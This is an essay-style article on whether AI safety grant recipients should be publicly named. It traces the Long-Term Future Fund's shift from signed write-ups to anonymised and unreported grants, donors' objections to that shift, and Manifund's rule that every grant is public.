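# Whether the recipients of AI safety grants should be publicly named

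## How AI safety grants were reported up to 2021, and why some recipients asked not to be named

Grants for AI safety pay for research, training and policy work intended to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Funders disagree about how much to tell the public about who receives them. Some publish every recipient's name, while others let recipients be listed anonymously or leave their grants off the public list. This disagreement developed at one fund between 2019 and 2021. Its managers at first published pages of signed opinion on named people, but later told applicants that they did not have to be named or listed publicly.

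That fund was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). It was part of EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The LTFF pooled donations, and a small team of mostly part-time managers evaluated and voted on applications. When EA Funds announced in 2026 that the LTFF was closing, it reported that the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $42,000 on average.

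The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) helps large donors, chiefly the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, decide where to give. It uses the S-Process, in which several evaluators value applications and software combines their valuations into grants. The SFF recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names most of the recipients. The SFF generally does not arrange grants to individuals, according to *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*. Manifund is a website where donors give budgets to regrantors, who give the money away on their own judgement. It publicly lists those grants by project, amount and month.

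Naming matters most at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), because so many of its grants were small and went to individuals. Of the 23 grants it recommended in April 2019, 20 were for individuals, in amounts from $10,000 to $70,000. Some of that money was for living costs, so listing a grant publicly could come close to publishing someone's income. The fund was also spending other people's money. Its *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) explains that donors had trusted the managers personally to spend the money as intended, and that this was why the managers were closing the fund when they left. Small donors who wanted to check how the money was spent had to rely mainly on the payout reports, the fund's public accounts of its grants in each period.

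A fund can disclose a grant more or less fully:

| Level | What the public sees | What a donor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Full write-up | Name, amount, purpose and a fund manager's reasons | Who got the money, and whether the reasons hold up |
| Listing | Name, amount and a short purpose | Who got the money, but not why |
| Anonymised grant | Amount and purpose, without the name | The kind of work, but not whether the recipient is a manager's friend |
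| Total only | One sum covering all the private grants | How large the hidden part is |
| Unreported grant with no published total | Nothing | Nothing |

### Signed write-ups, 2019 and 2020

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) started at the top of that table. In April 2019 it published recommendations worth $923,150, each with a name, an amount and a sentence on the project, followed by a rationale signed by the fund manager most enthusiastic about the grant (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). Some rationales were two sentences long, but Oliver Habryka wrote 14, several at great length. He thought that funders in effective altruism gave too little feedback, and he wanted to explain his actual reasons, even where an easier argument was available.

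Habryka often based his funding decisions on his view of the person. He told readers which recipient he felt least confident about. He wrote that one researcher's line of work was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems as he saw them, and that the grant endorsed only the researcher's way of working. In another write-up, he discussed a recipient's burnout and described what he would want to see before recommending more money. These comments weren't hostile, since he had chosen to fund these people, but they appeared under the recipients' names on a public forum where a future employer could find them.

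The Long-Term Future Fund also named recipients before their payments were certain. The grants on its April list were still subject to checks by the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that handled the payments at the time. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) payout page records $875,150 and 21 grantees, two fewer than the list. Its *August 2019* (2019) report, on a round of $415,697, also named applicants whom the fund had recommended but never paid, because they had found other money or changed their plans.

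Many readers liked the detail. One commenter found the April 2019 report more transparent than a typical report from GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for publishing its reasoning. Another thought significantly better of the fund after reading it. The LTFF's sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund (2021), adopted the same style two years later. One reader went from strong scepticism to tentative excitement about one of its grants because of the write-up, and felt more comfortable about giving in future.

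The April 2019 thread drew more than 180 comments, some harsh enough that other commenters objected. Those who objected were mostly worried about Habryka, who had 14 write-ups to defend. One of them also predicted that recipients would become less willing to let the fund discuss them in public if readers ridiculed the results. Another asked people to keep their objections impersonal by phrasing them as general rules, and offered three sample criticisms, one of which still named a recipient in connection with burnout. A would-be applicant disagreed with the calls for restraint and argued that people who steer so much money should welcome all the criticism they can get. That is a fair demand to make of fund managers, but harder to make of someone who asked for a few months' living costs.

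The Long-Term Future Fund continued to name every grantee for another year. Its *April 2020* (2020) report lists $488,350 in grants to 13 grantees, with a name, an amount and a purpose for each.

### The first anonymised grants

By November 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund had received feedback that its payout reports might discourage people who did not want their grants described in detail (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). It urged them to apply anyway. The fund showed recipients the text about them before publication, and if they were still unwilling to have the grant reported, it could refer the application to a private donor who published nothing, or make an anonymised grant. It had just made its first anonymised grant, of up to $40,000, to a PhD student who strongly preferred not to have a personalised report. With the student's permission, the fund published the grant in this form, partly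 to let other applicants know that the option existed.

The fund's managers conceded that anonymity made it harder for donors to hold them to account, and they tried to compensate. Every manager had approved the grant, and none had a conflict of interest. They also asked Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher with no tie to the fund, to review it. Shah thought it was clearly above the bar for funding, with a minor worry that the student might leave safety work after graduating. Outside review seems a good substitute for publicity when the concern is favouritism, since the reviewer knows who the recipient is. Donors still have to trust the fund's choice of reviewer, and each review takes up an expert's time.

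The next round, covered in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report, was much larger, with 27 grants worth $1,650,795. Most of the report was as frank as before, and for one named researcher it even gave the number of managers who had awarded the maximum score. Two entries listed the recipient as "Anonymous", one for $33,000 and one for $41,869, together about 4.5% of the money. The fund had also referred two further grants to private funders, and the report gave only their number and their total, $120,000. A fund may refer a grant for reasons other than privacy, so the $120,000 does not measure how much recipients wanted to keep private.

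Readers can still identify a grant recipient from a write-up that leaves out the name. The LTFF's rationales relied on biographical facts, such as where someone had studied, who vouched for them and what they had published. Each fact rules out most of the field, and AI safety in 2021 was a small field in which many people knew one another, so a handful of facts could leave a single candidate. The details that help a donor judge a grant are largely the ones that identify the recipient, so careful editing is not enough and the fund has to publish less. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF from February 2021, later acknowledged the problem in a discussion on the EA Funds forum page, writing that the anonymised reports "were still more detailed than people would like".

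### The November 2021 opt-out

Bergal made that remark beneath the announcement of a new policy. In November 2021, she and Jonas Vollmer made public reports optional at all of the EA Funds, including the LTFF. Declining a report would "very rarely" affect the chance of a grant for an individual or a new organisation, and the fund would contact anyone for whom it made a substantial difference. It might slightly lower the chance for an established organisation, though such an organisation could usually have individuals' names left out of its report. If the managers felt uneasy about spending EA Funds money privately, they might ask to forward the application to private donors or another large funder.

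Bergal and Vollmer did not explain why they were stricter with established organisations, but it was probably because organisations have less privacy to protect than individuals. The reason for the forwarding clause is clearer. The managers expected some requests that they would not want to fund anonymously from the pool, and referring these elsewhere meant that the fund's donors would not finance them. The applicant then needed a second funder to agree, which a fund manager later admitted in the same thread could bring delay and uncertainty.

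When a reader asked for the reasoning, Bergal said that several people had told the fund they were not applying because they did not want a public report. She sympathised, especially with individuals, who might worry about future job prospects or not want it widely known that they had asked for money for mental health support. She wanted the LTFF to become a default source of money for individuals and new organisations, which it could not be if publicity kept some of them away. She judged that the benefit of funding more people outweighed the loss of transparency.

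It is hard to tell how many people publicity kept away, because "several people" is not a count and a fund cannot easily survey those who never apply. Applications had already tripled in the November 2020 round, when the fund still expected to report every grant in some form, and the fund guessed that better outreach explained most of the rise. So compulsory reporting was not deterring most applicants. It may still have deterred a few very good ones, which was enough for Bergal's argument.

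The new policy also went further than the 2020 feedback required, by letting recipients stay off the list entirely. That feedback concerned grants "described in detail". Listing only a name, an amount and one line of purpose would have met the objection and still let donors see where the money went. When a reader suggested publishing totals by type of grant, Bergal liked the idea and guessed that most recipients would agree to it, but she wanted them to be free to opt out of even very broad categories.

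In January 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund was still publishing long write-ups, and it warned readers that many entries in its report on grants made through July 2021 were very detailed. It later published fewer of them because of its workload. The fund made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 between March 2022 and March 2023, and Bergal replaced compulsory write-ups with a database of short entries. Recipients who agreed to be public then faced far less exposure than in 2019, but the fund kept the opt-out.

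Bergal reviewed both decisions in August 2023, when she stepped down as chair. She still endorsed the opt-out and thought it had brought the fund better grants. She gave no examples, which would have been difficult under a policy that let recipients stay anonymous. She said the two changes gave up some of the fund's contribution to shared knowledge to make more good grants. She had always cared more about the grants, but acknowledged that others could reasonably disagree. Several people had told her they missed the detailed reports.

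### What recipients wanted to avoid

Nearly everything on record about recipients' motives comes from their funders. The best-documented motive is that some applicants did not want a stranger's assessment of them on the internet. The LTFF reported this feedback in 2020. It is consistent with the wishes of the one recipient the fund described, the PhD student who objected to a personalised report, though the fund did not say why the student objected.

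The evidence for career risk is Bergal's phrase about job prospects. She did not say which jobs, and neither the policy nor her explanation of it mentions academics or government staff. As a guess, an academic's hiring committee might read that a funder doubted the value of the applicant's research, or a civil servant's employer might ask why an outside group was paying them.

The evidence is somewhat better for health as a reason to ask not to be named. Bergal gave mental health support as an example of something a person might not want widely known, though she did not report that any recipient had said so. The fund had, however, published material of this kind in its April 2019 write-up on burnout. The purpose of such a grant is as sensitive as the recipient's name, and a published purpose that mentions treatment becomes risky once anyone works out who the recipient is.

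The reasons given in 2021 do not include hazardous information, meaning research details that could help someone cause harm. Removing the recipient's name from a dangerous project would not help if the description stayed public, so the fund would have to withhold the grant's purpose. The closest support for this reason comes from 2026, when EA Funds wrote of the LTFF's successor that "some impactful work requires privacy", without saying what kind of work.

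The remaining motive, reluctance to be publicly linked with effective altruism, is plausible, but Bergal did not list it among her reasons. It is more plausible after November 2022, when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX damaged the reputation of the movement, which FTX's founder had funded, but the opt-out came a year before that. In its closing statement of 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) wrote that some of its more unusual grants had threatened the reputations of the Centre for Effective Altruism and the movement. Such a risk gives a funder its own reasons to prefer not to name recipients, though nothing in the statement suggests that the LTFF used the opt-out for that purpose.

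## Donors' objections to unreported grants, and the fund's replies, 2021 to 2024

After the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made public reports optional in November 2021, a substantial minority of its recipients opted out. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023. Of those recipients, 52 asked the fund to publish nothing about their grants, which totalled $1.41 million. The fund paid out $5,363,105 in 141 grants over the next 11 months, according to *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). In that period, 25 recipients asked for an anonymised entry and 13 asked for no report.

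The shares depend on whether the totals, 327 grants for the first period and 141 for the second, include the unreported grants. The published lists suggest they do. For the second period, Zhang and colleagues list 128 grants, and adding the 13 unreported ones gives exactly 141. For the first period, the fund listed about 260 grants, and adding the 52 unreported ones gives about 313. That is a little short of 327, but if the total excluded unreported grants, the fund should have listed all 327.

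Bergal and colleagues gave no total for anonymised grants in the first period, but their list contains 69 entries under "Anonymous", worth about $2.06 million. The largest was $250,000 for a conference.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All grants paid | 327 grants, $12.16 million | 141 grants, $5.36 million |
| Unreported grants | 52 grants, $1.41 million | 13 grants, $529,819 |
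| Unreported share | 16% of grants, 12% of money | 9% of grants, 10% of money |
| Average unreported grant | $27,100 | $40,800 |
| Anonymised grants | 69 grants, about $2.06 million | 25 grants, $790,251 |
| Anonymised share | 21% of grants, 17% of money | 18% of grants, 15% of money |
| Average anonymised grant | $29,900 | $31,600 |

Altogether, the fund withheld the recipient's name for roughly 29% of its money in the first period and 25% in the second. The anonymised figures are less certain than the rest. In the second period, the anonymous entries on the list total about $1.01 million, but the fund reported $790,251, probably because the list includes money awarded and the report includes only money paid. The first period's $2.06 million also comes from the list, so it may be somewhat too high.

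### What donors objected to, and what the managers replied

The first objections came within three weeks of the announcement, in the comments beneath it on the EA Funds forum page. One reader, DevonFritz, doubted that paying for someone's mental health support was the best way to improve the long-term future, and would be less likely to donate to a fund that paid for it. If the fund kept such grants private, donors who shared this doubt would never find out about them. In April 2022 another reader, jayquigley, asked how the fund could convince donors that their money was not going into "mysterious black holes".

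Caleb Parikh, who had just become interim project lead of EA Funds, answered two days later. He wrote that EA Funds referred private grants to private funders so that donors would not fund projects they could see little or nothing of. He thought the funds mostly suited donors who were happy to rely on the managers' judgement, and that others could probably find a better fit elsewhere. He admitted that the funds tried hard to serve recipients and might serve donors less well as a result.

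Parikh told donors that the LTFF generally referred private grants to other funders, but the fund's own figures contradict this. Bergal and colleagues counted only two referrals, worth $501,000 together, in the period when 52 recipients went unreported. The LTFF therefore seems to have paid for the 52 unreported grants itself, with its donors' money. Parikh may have been thinking only of private grants that made the managers uneasy, which the 2021 policy proposed to forward. The managers may also have kept referrals for large requests, since the two referrals averaged about $250,000, nine times the average unreported grant. But his answer was general, and a donor who relied on it would have been wrong about where the money went. Linch Zhang, an LTFF manager, later repeated the claim in the same thread, though he warned that he did not handle operations and could be mistaken.

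One critic was willing to trust the managers' judgement if donors could check their decisions afterwards. Zhang advised donors who required this not to give to the fund. He suggested they give directly to good projects in their own networks, to established organisations or to the Longtermism Fund, a new pooled fund. This was honest, but it did not answer the critic, who wanted a way to find out if the trust had been misplaced.

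Donors could judge the managers by the grants that the fund published with names, which still made up most of the money. Recipients chose which grants to hide, so the managers were not simply publishing their best decisions. The published grants would mislead donors only in two cases, neither of which an outsider can rule out: if managers were less careful when they knew nobody would see the result, or if the people who asked for privacy tended to have weaker projects.

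#### Money for friends

The same critic pointed out that the managers could be giving money to charities run by their friends without donors knowing. Parikh replied that the vast majority of projects did not opt out of public reporting, and that the charity's trustees had oversight of large grants. "Vast majority" is a fair description of the 84% of grants that the fund listed in some form, but it overstates how often donors could see who was paid, because the fund named only about 63% of recipients in the first period. Trustee oversight of large grants also does little to check a typical unreported grant of $27,000, unless the trustees counted that amount as large.

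Another commenter compared an appeal to trust with a con man's patter. Zhang was hurt and tried to work out how he could prove his innocence, but found that he would need sophisticated audits and information he didn't have (the exchange is on the same EA Funds page). He assumed, but had not checked, that the host charity and its large funders had good auditors. When the commenter assured him that nobody seriously thought he was a con artist, Zhang replied that this was too generous and that people should assume the ordinary rate of dishonesty.

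Zhang was right that a list of recipients cannot prove that a charity is honest, that a full proof would also require the donors' names, and that charities normally leave this work to accountants and auditors. But auditors mainly check that a payment happened and was recorded correctly, so a grant to a manager's flatmate can easily pass an audit. Readers who know the people involved are much more likely than auditors to notice the connection, but they need the recipient's name to do so.

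The fund had used a conflict-of-interest check and an outside review for its first anonymised grant. These would have been a better answer to the charge of favouritism than the trustees or the auditors gave, but neither Parikh nor Zhang proposed them as a standing rule for private grants.

#### FTX and "most people"

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 gave the critics a new argument. Within days a commenter asked whether the managers had reconsidered how far the public should trust organisations that did not disclose where their money went. Another exchange raised the concern that mismanagement at EA Funds, one of the movement's main charities, would damage all of effective altruism. Zhang suggested that anyone seriously worried about fraud could plan an investigation of the movement's charities, starting by talking to good auditors.

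The comparison with FTX is weaker than it looks, because FTX misused its customers' deposits, and a public list of its charitable grants would not have exposed that. But donors could reasonably conclude from the collapse that a good reputation inside the movement was poor evidence of honesty, and Parikh and Zhang were asking them to rely on something close to reputation.

In August 2022 a commenter, RobertJones, objected that EA Funds was being recommended to people who had no basis for judging its managers. Parikh had said that EA Funds suited donors who trusted its managers. But Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, advised "most people" to donate through a reputable fund, and the first four of the eight funds it listed belonged to EA Funds. None of those four funds' pages mentioned unreported grants among the reasons a donor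 might choose not to give. Zhang agreed the same day that there seemed to be "a communication mismatch", though he thought outsiders could understand the animal welfare and global health funds more easily than the LTFF.

The managers had no good answer to RobertJones's objection, but a one-sentence warning on a web page would have resolved it. The warning would have let donors decide for themselves without harming recipients. In April 2024, 20 months later, another commenter found that Giving What We Can was still presenting the funds in the same way.

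### What the law required

The law would not have given the critics much more than they already had. The LTFF was a project of two charities, Effective Ventures Foundation in the UK and its US counterpart, EV US. A donation to the fund was legally a donation to one of them.

According to its *Charitable Solicitation Disclosures*, EV US is a tax-exempt charity that publishes its finances in Form 990, the annual return that US charities file with the tax authorities. On that form, a charity must name each US organisation it gives more than $5,000 in grants in a year. For grants to individuals in the US, it reports only the type of assistance, the number of recipients and the total. These figures cover the whole charity, so a donor to the LTFF could not use them to identify the fund's own grants.

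Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, file Form 990-PF instead. They generally have to list their grant recipients by name, including individuals. An applicant who wanted privacy could therefore be named in a public tax return if the LTFF referred them to a private foundation. A wealthy individual giving from their own bank account does not have to file such a list.

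UK accounting rules require charities to name the institutions that receive their significant grants, but not individuals. A charity can also withhold an institution's name if publishing it would cause serious prejudice. According to a commenter in the thread, Effective Ventures listed grantees in its annual trustees' report, leaving out individuals and anyone who received less than £25,000. The commenter concluded that an organisation that received more than this could expect to appear in the accounts, whatever it had asked the LTFF for, and that the 2021 announcement did not warn applicants about this. Another participant expected the report to list a grant to a computer science department at Cambridge, but could not find it. They also supposed that nearly all the secret grants went to individuals, whom the list left out.

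If that guess was right, neither country required the fund to publish the names donors were asking for. So the fund could not cite a legal duty when a recipient objected to disclosure, and complying with the law did not show donors that it had disclosed enough.

### Compromises that readers and managers proposed

DevonFritz had suggested publishing totals by type of grant, such as $100,000 for individuals' mental health in one quarter. Such a figure would have given sceptical donors the information they wanted without identifying anyone, but the two later reports gave only one total for all unreported grants. The fund could easily have published a breakdown of the 52 unreported grants, and this would have been unlikely to expose anybody. When there were only 13, it would have needed broad categories, since a category containing a single unusual project can reveal the recipient.

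Others wanted the right to privacy to depend on the size of the grant. One commenter on the 2023 report favoured fairly strong anonymity for small grants and junior researchers, but a different balance for someone receiving $200,000 a year. Of the 69 anonymised grants on the fund's list for the first period, 48 were for $30,000 or less. Naming everyone above that line would have exposed 21 recipients and accounted for about three-quarters of the anonymised money. Some of those 21 might have declined the grant or never applied, and that risk led Bergal to adopt the opt-out. Still, a threshold seems better than a single rule for everyone, because a student with a $3,000 grant has as much to lose from publicity as anyone, and donors have little reason to care about $3,000.

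In another forum discussion of EA Funds' secret grants, a commenter proposed further safeguards. The fund could cap the size of each private grant and the share of its money going to such grants, and apply stricter conflict-of-interest rules to them. It could also convene a jury of randomly chosen donors, who would sign confidentiality agreements, read about the larger private grants and vote on whether each grant, and the secrecy around it, was reasonable. The fund would publish the votes. The commenter would have let the fund withhold some names from the jury. A critic objected that this could hide grants to known bad actors, whom the managers might not recognise or might not mind funding. The objection is a good one, because jurors judging a project without the recipient's name could not detect favouritism.

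A fund manager suggested in 2023 that recipients could allow the fund to share private write-ups with donors who had given more than a certain amount. The fund would pay for grants that no donor could see from a separate pool, with its own fundraising. The separate pool would have made Parikh's 2022 assurance true, because ordinary donors would no longer have paid for those grants. The private write-ups would have helped small donors less, though they had the fewest other ways to find out what the fund was doing.

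#### Earmarking

A critic asked for earmarking, which would let donors restrict their own money to publicly reported grants. Parikh replied that it would probably change nothing, because other donors' unrestricted money would pay for the private grants instead. He described those grants as very few, although they numbered 52 out of 327, or nearly one in six. He offered to request the feature if he saw more demand, and said it would take some administrative work. A fund manager made a similar offer beneath the 2023 report.

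In an example from that discussion, a fund spends $100, of which $10 goes to anonymous grants, and donors earmark $80 for public grants only. The fund spends the remaining $20, which is unrestricted, on $10 of anonymous grants and $10 of public ones. Half of the unrestricted money now goes to anonymous grants, but the fund still spends $90 on public grants and $10 on anonymous ones, as it would without the earmarks. In general, if a share *a* of spending is anonymous and donors earmark a share *e* for public grants, anonymous grants take up *a*/(1 − *e*) of the unrestricted money. The fund has to cut its anonymous grants only when *e* exceeds 1 − *a*, which is 90% in this example.

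For the LTFF, the threshold is about 90% if donors object only to unreported grants, and between 70% and 75% if they object to every grant without a name. Ordinary donors could not have reached either figure, because Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. Even if every other donor had earmarked everything, that unrestricted 45% would have covered all the private grants.

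The manager who worked out the example still saw a point in earmarking. Donors who did not earmark would see half of their money go to anonymous grants, and some of them might start to earmark or stop giving. The manager also suspected that many objectors cared less about the fund's overall spending than about keeping their own money out of anonymous grants and not feeling duped. Earmarking could satisfy that wish, but outsiders would know no more about the private grants than before.

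### Doubts inside the fund

Some of the fund's own managers were uneasy about how little donors could see. In 2023 Oliver Habryka, who was still a manager and had written the longest of the 2019 write-ups, announced a separate programme called Lightspeed Grants. He wrote that people who gave to a fund like the LTFF had relatively little insight into the grants it made, "especially with the decrease in grant writeups". He had a reason to stress this, because he was promoting an alternative in which donors could read applications themselves. He also complained more about missing explanations than about missing names.

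In the discussion beneath the 2023 report, one participant suspected that some recipients wanted privacy because they did not want a fairly small grant to associate them with effective altruism, especially early in their careers. A fund manager answered that nearly all recipients were already closely involved with that community or its neighbours, and that most of those who asked for privacy wanted to keep the connection from becoming widely known, which gave the manager more mixed feelings about their requests. Someone writing for the fund also acknowledged that some applicants asked for privacy because their research could be dangerous if published. These were a small minority of the anonymous applications, and the writer did not want to use them as an excuse if donors generally opposed anonymous grants.

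In the 2024 report, Zhang wrote that he did not love giving anonymous grants and had "updated slightly against them" over the past year. He had originally understood them as a way to protect people with sensitive personal circumstances and, less often, to let people work confidentially on hazardous subjects, but he now thought this purpose had been "somewhat eroded". He thought it plausible that some recipients asked for anonymity just because a public funding source can be annoying, though he gave no count of such requests. He found them understandable individually, but thought they left everyone worse informed.

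Zhang made these remarks while describing an anonymous grant that he strongly supported and that the report listed among its highlights. The $17,000 went to someone studying the security of new biotechnology, who had raised most of the year's money elsewhere and asked the fund for the rest. Zhang consulted an academic in the field and then a biosecurity researcher outside academia, and both approved of the approach and the applicant. He thought it might have been the fund's best biosecurity grant of the year, or at least in the top three, partly because the applicant could work discreetly, without an academic's pressure to publish. He also saw real risks in the work and would have preferred to rely less on his advisers' judgement. He and the recipient agreed to leave out some details.

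Zhang hoped that such descriptions would keep the "~10%" of grants that were anonymous from looking like a black box to small donors. That figure fits only the unreported grants; with anonymised grants included, 27% of the period's grants had no publicly named recipient. He said his change of mind was a personal view, and noted that one fellow manager had read an earlier draft and disagreed with it.

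## Manifund's rule that every grant is public, and what being named has brought recipients

In 2023, Manifund opened a regranting programme that allowed no private grants. At the time, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) were still defending theirs. Manifund's programme had about $2 million to give away over six months, through 14 regrantors with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each.

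A regrantor who chooses a project explains the grant in writing. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legal and fits Manifund's charitable mission, and the recipient can then withdraw the money. The site shows the names of the regrantor and the recipient, the project, the amount and the regrantor's reasons. Manifund argued at the launch that publishing these details would let the public give useful feedback, hold regrantors to account and see who had a good track record.

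People looking for money can also post a project on the site and wait for a regrantor or donor to fund it. Their request is public from the start, so people who get nothing are publicly named too. The LTFF never disclosed this much, since even its 2019 reports named only people its managers had recommended.

Manifund acknowledged that some grants should not be public, and it told people with sensitive projects to apply to the LTFF, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) or Open Philanthropy instead. So its rule can be absolute only while other funders accept private applications. The SFF generally does not arrange grants to individuals, and Open Philanthropy has sometimes named them. For example, Open Philanthropy's page about a $2,869,940 grant for technology policy fellows lists the fellows and the organisations that hosted them. Individuals who wanted privacy were therefore left mainly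 with the LTFF, which was closing in 2026.

The rule requires Manifund to disclose who receives money, but not who donates it. Of the first $2 million, $1.5 million came from a donor whom Manifund did not name and who nominated the regrantors with the largest budgets. Readers could not tell whether this donor had an interest in the projects. Donors' privacy is easier to defend than recipients', because donors are giving away their own money, but this donor also helped choose who would distribute it. In 2026, Manifund began inviting people donating at least $50,000 to act as their own regrantors. Under the rule, their names would appear beside their grants.

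### Chen's case for openness, and two objections

Ozzie Gooen, who had served on the LTFF, welcomed the programme in a comment on the launch announcement. But he thought some information should eventually be visible only to donors, giving as an example an entry on the site about medical expenses. Austin Chen, a founder of Manifund, replied that in an ideal world almost nothing would be private, except perhaps hazardous information such as how to build a bomb. He admitted that this was an unusual view, which came from his experience at Manifold, a prediction-market company he had co-founded, where he thought openness had been very good for growth.

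A start-up that publishes its own plans takes the risk itself, but Manifund's rule puts much of the risk on recipients, who may need the money badly and have few other places to ask. The comparison with Manifold therefore does not answer Gooen's point. Chen's second argument was better. Manifund was one small funder among several, so its strictness would not shut many people out. By that reasoning, the rule was likely to shut out more people in 2026, when applicants were about to lose the LTFF.

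Chen put the chance that Manifund would change course within 12 months at perhaps 30%, depending on feedback from recipients, regrantors and donors. There is no sign that it did. In January 2026, Manifund still stated that all grant information was public and sent sensitive projects to the same three funders, though its wording included "currently", which leaves room for a change. Later in 2026, in a post for donors who might fund their own regranting, Manifund called its public record of recipients, amounts and reasons a public good because it helps other funders find gaps.

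Another commenter on the launch accepted, for the sake of argument, that openness was best within the communities concerned, but pointed out that the rule affects recipients unequally. Someone called John Smith can take a public grant at little risk because a search for the name brings up thousands of other people, while a search for a rarer name may show the grant among the first results. The commenter suggested making grants harder to find through a search for the recipient's name. A site can do this by telling search engines not to list a page, and anyone who visits the site directly can still read it.

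Hiding Manifund's own pages from search engines seems a good compromise, since donors browsing the site would lose nothing while an employer doing a routine search would probably miss the grant. It works less well once other sites copy the data. The EA Grants Database, for example, collects grant data published by major funders connected with effective altruism, and its maintainer can update it in seconds with a script. In March 2026 Longterm Wiki (2026) created a separate page for a $50,000 grant that the LTFF had made in April 2019, with the recipient's name in its own field. Manifund would have no control over copies like these.

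### Whether publicity helps recipients raise money

Manifund's main example of a recipient that gained from publicity is Timaeus, an AI safety research group that got its first funding, $143,000, from four regrantors in August 2023. When it announced its 2025 programme, Manifund wrote that early public comments from two of them, Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, had "likely helped" Timaeus raise more from the SFF. Hubinger gave first, and his endorsement also led two other regrantors to add money.

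Timaeus later merged with an organisation called Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Manifund calculated that if its early grant of $143,000 had been a stake in a start-up, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting up to then. The regrantors seem to have chosen well, but this figure can't be used to determine how much publicity contributed. Timaeus needed the money whether or not the grant was public, and Hubinger could have recommended it to the SFF privately.

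Two smaller cases show more directly how publicity can bring in money. A review of AI safety research began with an $8,000 regrant, and after Chen mentioned it in a forum post, Coefficient Giving paid for the rest. Neuronpedia, which makes tools for studying the inner workings of AI models, posted a $2,500 proposal that regrantors noticed, and it later raised money from the LTFF, the SFF and others. In both cases, though, people found the project through a post or a proposal, and a name in a list of past grants might not have had the same effect.

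All these examples come from Manifund's fundraising posts, for which it naturally chose its successes. A fair test would compare the later fundraising of named recipients with that of similar people who received anonymised grants. Outsiders cannot make that comparison because they don't know who received the anonymised grants.

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants, worth $5.1 million, that Manifund had published by July 2026. They went to 201 projects and averaged about $15,400, a little over a third of the LTFF's average. Many paid for things that LTFF applicants might prefer to keep private, such as three months of retraining for a career in AI safety ($32,000), "general career support" ($38,000) or an emergency trip to a conference ($500). So plenty of people will accept small personal grants in public, though the list cannot show how many others saw the rule and never applied.

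Regrantors gave about $21,000 in three grants to one project on the list whose title includes what looks like an online pseudonym. If Manifund lets recipients use pseudonyms, they can build a public reputation without giving an employer a name to search for. In stating its rule, Manifund refers only to the recipient's "identity" and doesn't specify whether that has to be a legal name.

For the eight projects that received the most money in the 2025 cycle, the page also shows the opening lines of written reasons from 19 of the 25 regrantors involved. The other six may have given theirs on the projects' own pages. The reasons shown are nearly all praise, whereas the LTFF's 2019 reports also included the managers' doubts. Regrantors who work in the same small field as their recipients have good reason to be more polite. A donor reading Manifund's site therefore learns who received the money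 and what a supporter liked about them, but may not learn what worried that supporter.

### Evaluating past recipients by name

Names also let outsiders check what became of a grant. Nuño Sempere, an independent researcher, did this for the LTFF's rounds of November 2018 and April 2019 in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). He searched for each recipient on Google and two forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and judged from what he found whether the grant had succeeded. The recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He kept the searches brief and contacted few people, aiming to get most of the value in a fraction of the time.

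| Sempere's judgement | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because he saw a conflict of interest. He described the success rate as 30 to 40%, which was a little low by his own figures. Eleven of the 23 grants, with 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected, and he could not judge another six.

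Those six grants accounted for more than a third of the money, and they show how naming recipients can mislead people. Sempere was at first inclined to think that people with no visible results had produced nothing. When he followed up on some of the grants, he found work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to interpret. An employer who looked up a recipient would probably not follow up, and might mistake a lack of visible results for failure.

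Sempere wrote an assessment of every grant he evaluated but did not publish most of them. In a separate post asking what the norms should be, Sempere (2021), in *Measure is unceasing*, set out five options:

1. publish every evaluation, including the negative ones
2. publish all but the most embarrassing, with a summary
3. publish only the positive ones, with a summary
4. publish two examples and a summary
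5. publish the summary alone

He chose the fourth as the least risky. One of his examples was about a fairly public figure who made videos, and the other was about a private individual whom he had asked for permission. He shared the full version with some of the LTFF's managers, and a few found it at least somewhat useful.

Sempere's reasons for publishing totals were similar to those LTFF applicants gave for avoiding detailed reports. A researcher who had produced nothing might already feel bad, and a public verdict could lead others to treat them poorly. Most had probably taken a risky bet in good faith. His judgements were also speculative, so a mistake could do one person a lot of harm. But he could do the work only because the LTFF had published the recipients' names. His totals gave donors a useful measure of the fund's success and spared recipients most of the embarrassment. The LTFF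 could have later commissioned a similar study of its private grants from a researcher who agreed to keep the names confidential.

### Scrutiny of a regrantor

Critics of the LTFF had worried that its managers might fund their friends, but they had no way to check. At Manifund, an anonymous commenter found a possible conflict of interest in the launch announcement. The commenter asked why a regrantor with a close personal tie to a person running the programme had $50,000 to give away, and wondered whether "corrupt" was too strong a word. The commenter had met the regrantor, which few auditors would have done, and described them as young and inexperienced.

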